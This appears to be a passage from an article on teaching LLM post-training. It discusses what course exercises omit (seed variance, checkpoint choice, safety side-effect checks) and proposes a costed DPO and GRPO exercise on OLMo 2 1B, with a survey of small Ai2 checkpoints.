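Students usually train once per setting, so they can't tell a real difference from chance. Changing the random seed moved the Tülu 3 70B SFT average by up to 2.6 points. At 8B the average moved by only 0.3 points, but those runs used more than 900,000 examples, and small student runs may vary more.

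Exercises that use the last checkpoint omit the choice of which checkpoint to keep. At all three sizes, the final Tülu 3 model comes from before the end of its RLVR run. OLMo 2 1B Instruct is the checkpoint from step 2,000 of a stage that lasted 2,604 steps when Banaei and colleagues repeated it. The best checkpoint depends on the benchmark. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

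### Which omissions matter most

Some omissions make little difference, based on the recipes' own results. Average scores varied by no more than 0.7 points across five judges, so a course can use whichever capable model is cheapest. None of those judges was small, however, so the result doesn't justify using a 1B judge. Averaging the weights of several SFT models changed the Tülu 3 scores by only 0.1 points.

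Students who use DPO can also skip the reward model, which Tülu 3's RLVR stage needed only to initialize PPO's value model. Training a reward model is still a good way to learn where the DPO loss comes from, but students don't need to do it to understand the later recipes.

Making preference data, running reinforcement learning after DPO and repeating runs with different seeds matter more. Each made a difference of two or three points in at least one experiment, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. A bad DPO setting can do more damage, and the worst one in Tülu 3 left the model nine points below its SFT checkpoint. Course staff can prevent that by finding a good setting in advance, but then students don't learn how the staff found it.

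The most serious omission is a check for side effects, especially on safety. Without it, a student can finish an exercise believing that preference training only improves a model. This omission is also one of the quickest to fix, since testing a small model on a few hundred more prompts takes minutes. Courses do have to handle harmful material with care, and the CS336 staff use an LLM judge partly because reading many harmful exchanges is hard on people.

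Exercises also omit the choice of starting checkpoint, because the course supplies one. In Tülu 3, the choice of base model affected MATH scores more than the math data did, and in the work on Olmo 3, a weaker SFT model overtook a stronger one after DPO. Geng and Lambert contrast research, which treats preference tuning as a standalone subject, with model development, where it is one part of a pipeline whose other parts keep changing. Exercises treat it as research does, so if a student finds that one preference dataset beats another, the result may hold only for the supplied checkpoint.

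Of the three, the SFT mixture has the largest effect on scores, but exploring it takes the most compute because each change requires another SFT run, and probably another DPO run to check whether any improvement remains. A course could at least have students remove one kind of data and compare scores on several skills, as the Tülu 3 team did.

### A proposed exercise

The following exercise would restore most of the missing steps at a cost that a course could afford. It is a proposal, not an existing assignment, and the costs are estimates. Students start from the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model and do the following:

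1. **Choose prompts.** Take 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 2 1B preference data and remove any that overlap with the test questions, using Tülu 3's eight-token rule.
2. **Sample responses.** For the on-policy set, sample four responses per prompt from the SFT model. For the off-policy set, sample two each from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.
3. **Judge them.** Have Qwen3 32B rate each response from 1 to 10. Within each set, mark the highest-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected, and drop ties.
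4. **Match the sets.** Keep only prompts that have a pair in both sets, then trim the sets until the average gap in ratings is about the same.
5. **Run DPO.** Train on each set at three learning rates, then repeat the best run for each with two more seeds.
6. **Run GRPO.** Train on GSM8K problems for 200 steps of 256 responses, starting from the SFT model and from the best DPO model for each set. Use two seeds for each starting point.
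7. **Evaluate four skills after every stage.** Use GSM8K for math, IFEval for instruction following, 500 chat prompts, and XSTest plus a set of jailbreak prompts for safety.

Matching the quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses helps separate the effect of on-policy responses from the effect of a wider gap. Tülu 3's test didn't separate the two. The chosen responses may still be better in one set than in the other. The delta learning results suggest that this difference matters less than the gap, but students should report the average quality of the chosen responses in each set.

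Banaei and colleagues' settings are a good starting point for the DPO runs. They used length-normalized DPO with a β of 5 and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the same as in Ai2's logged run. Students could try learning rates of 1, 2.5 and 5 × 10⁻⁶, since the best rate may be higher with their fewer than 10,000 pairs than with the 371,767 in the official data.

For chat, a judge should compare each new model's answers with those of the SFT model. AlpacaEval's usual baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is too strong for this purpose, since the SFT model beats it only 2.4% of the time. The judge should also be a different model from the one that rated the training pairs, or students may only measure how well their model has learned to match that judge's preferences.

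On a single H100, the work would take roughly this long:

| Step | Amount of work | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 80,000 responses of about 400 tokens | 1 |
| Judging | 20,000 groups of four responses | 3 |
| DPO | 10 runs of about 20 minutes | 3 |
| GRPO | 6 runs of about 2 hours | 12 |
| Evaluation | About 20 checkpoints, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Total | | 24 |

The GRPO figure follows the CS336 staff's estimate for runs with the same number of responses on a 1.5B model. The other estimates are rougher, so students should time a few hundred prompts before running the rest. Adding 50% for failed runs brings the total to 36 hours, or $72 at $2 per hour, which is less than the required CS336 assignment takes. A class could reduce the total further by sharing one set of judged responses, but then students wouldn't make their own.

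Some of the differences students measure may be too small to distinguish from noise. A GSM8K score of 60% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and an IFEval score of 67% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. In Ai2's full-scale training of the 1B model, RLVR raised the GSM8K score by 9.3 points, which would be easy to detect, while DPO lowered the safety score by 3.3 points, which might not be.

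The student runs are also much shorter. Each official RLVR stage generates about two million responses, and a student run of 200 steps with 256 responses per step generates less than 3% of that. The on-policy and off-policy models may well end up with indistinguishable scores, which would still be a useful result if students report the range across seeds instead of picking the better run.

### Which small checkpoints would work

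OLMo 2 1B suits this exercise because every stage is public. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct models. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* (2025) describes the final model as a further-trained version of one called RLVR1, so there is also a checkpoint between DPO and Instruct. Students can evaluate the released DPO and Instruct models alongside their own to see what the official amount of training achieves.

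The model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* mentions intermediate checkpoints from every 20 steps of RLVR, but an SFT model hasn't been through RLVR. The note probably belongs to the RLVR1 model. The card also warns that the OLMo 2 models have had limited safety training, so students should keep their models off public websites.

OLMoE is another small model with public stages. It has about 7B parameters but uses only about 1B for each token. Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct* reports average scores of 41.8 after SFT, 45.1 after DPO and 45.6 for the final model after RLVR. As in Tülu 3 8B, DPO raises the score much more than RLVR does. But all 7B parameters have to fit in memory, and with ordinary full finetuning the weights, gradients and optimizer state would take more than the 80 GB on one H100.

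Ai2 released a newer set of small models, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models with 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B parameters. They can't replace the OLMo 2 model directly, because the exercise starts after SFT and base models haven't been through it. Four fifths of their layers are recurrent, so staff would also need to check that the training and generation software supports these models. Olmo Hybrid's uneven results after post-training are another reason to run a trial first.

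The proposal has no SFT exercise, and Olmicro would be better for one. Students could train the same base model on two mixtures, one with math data and one without, and then train both resulting models with the same DPO setup. If compute scales with the number of parameters, SFT on the full Tülu 3 mixture would take about 7 H100-hours for the 275M model and 34 for the 1.4B model. Small models use a GPU less efficiently, so the real figures would be higher, but a tenth of the mixture should be affordable at either size.

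The smallest models may also be good enough for reinforcement learning. Ai2 reports that post-training substantially improved their mathematical reasoning with relatively little compute. The release also includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from pretraining and the two phases after it. Students could train an early and a late checkpoint of one model on the same SFT and DPO data and measure how much the result depends on the starting checkpoint.
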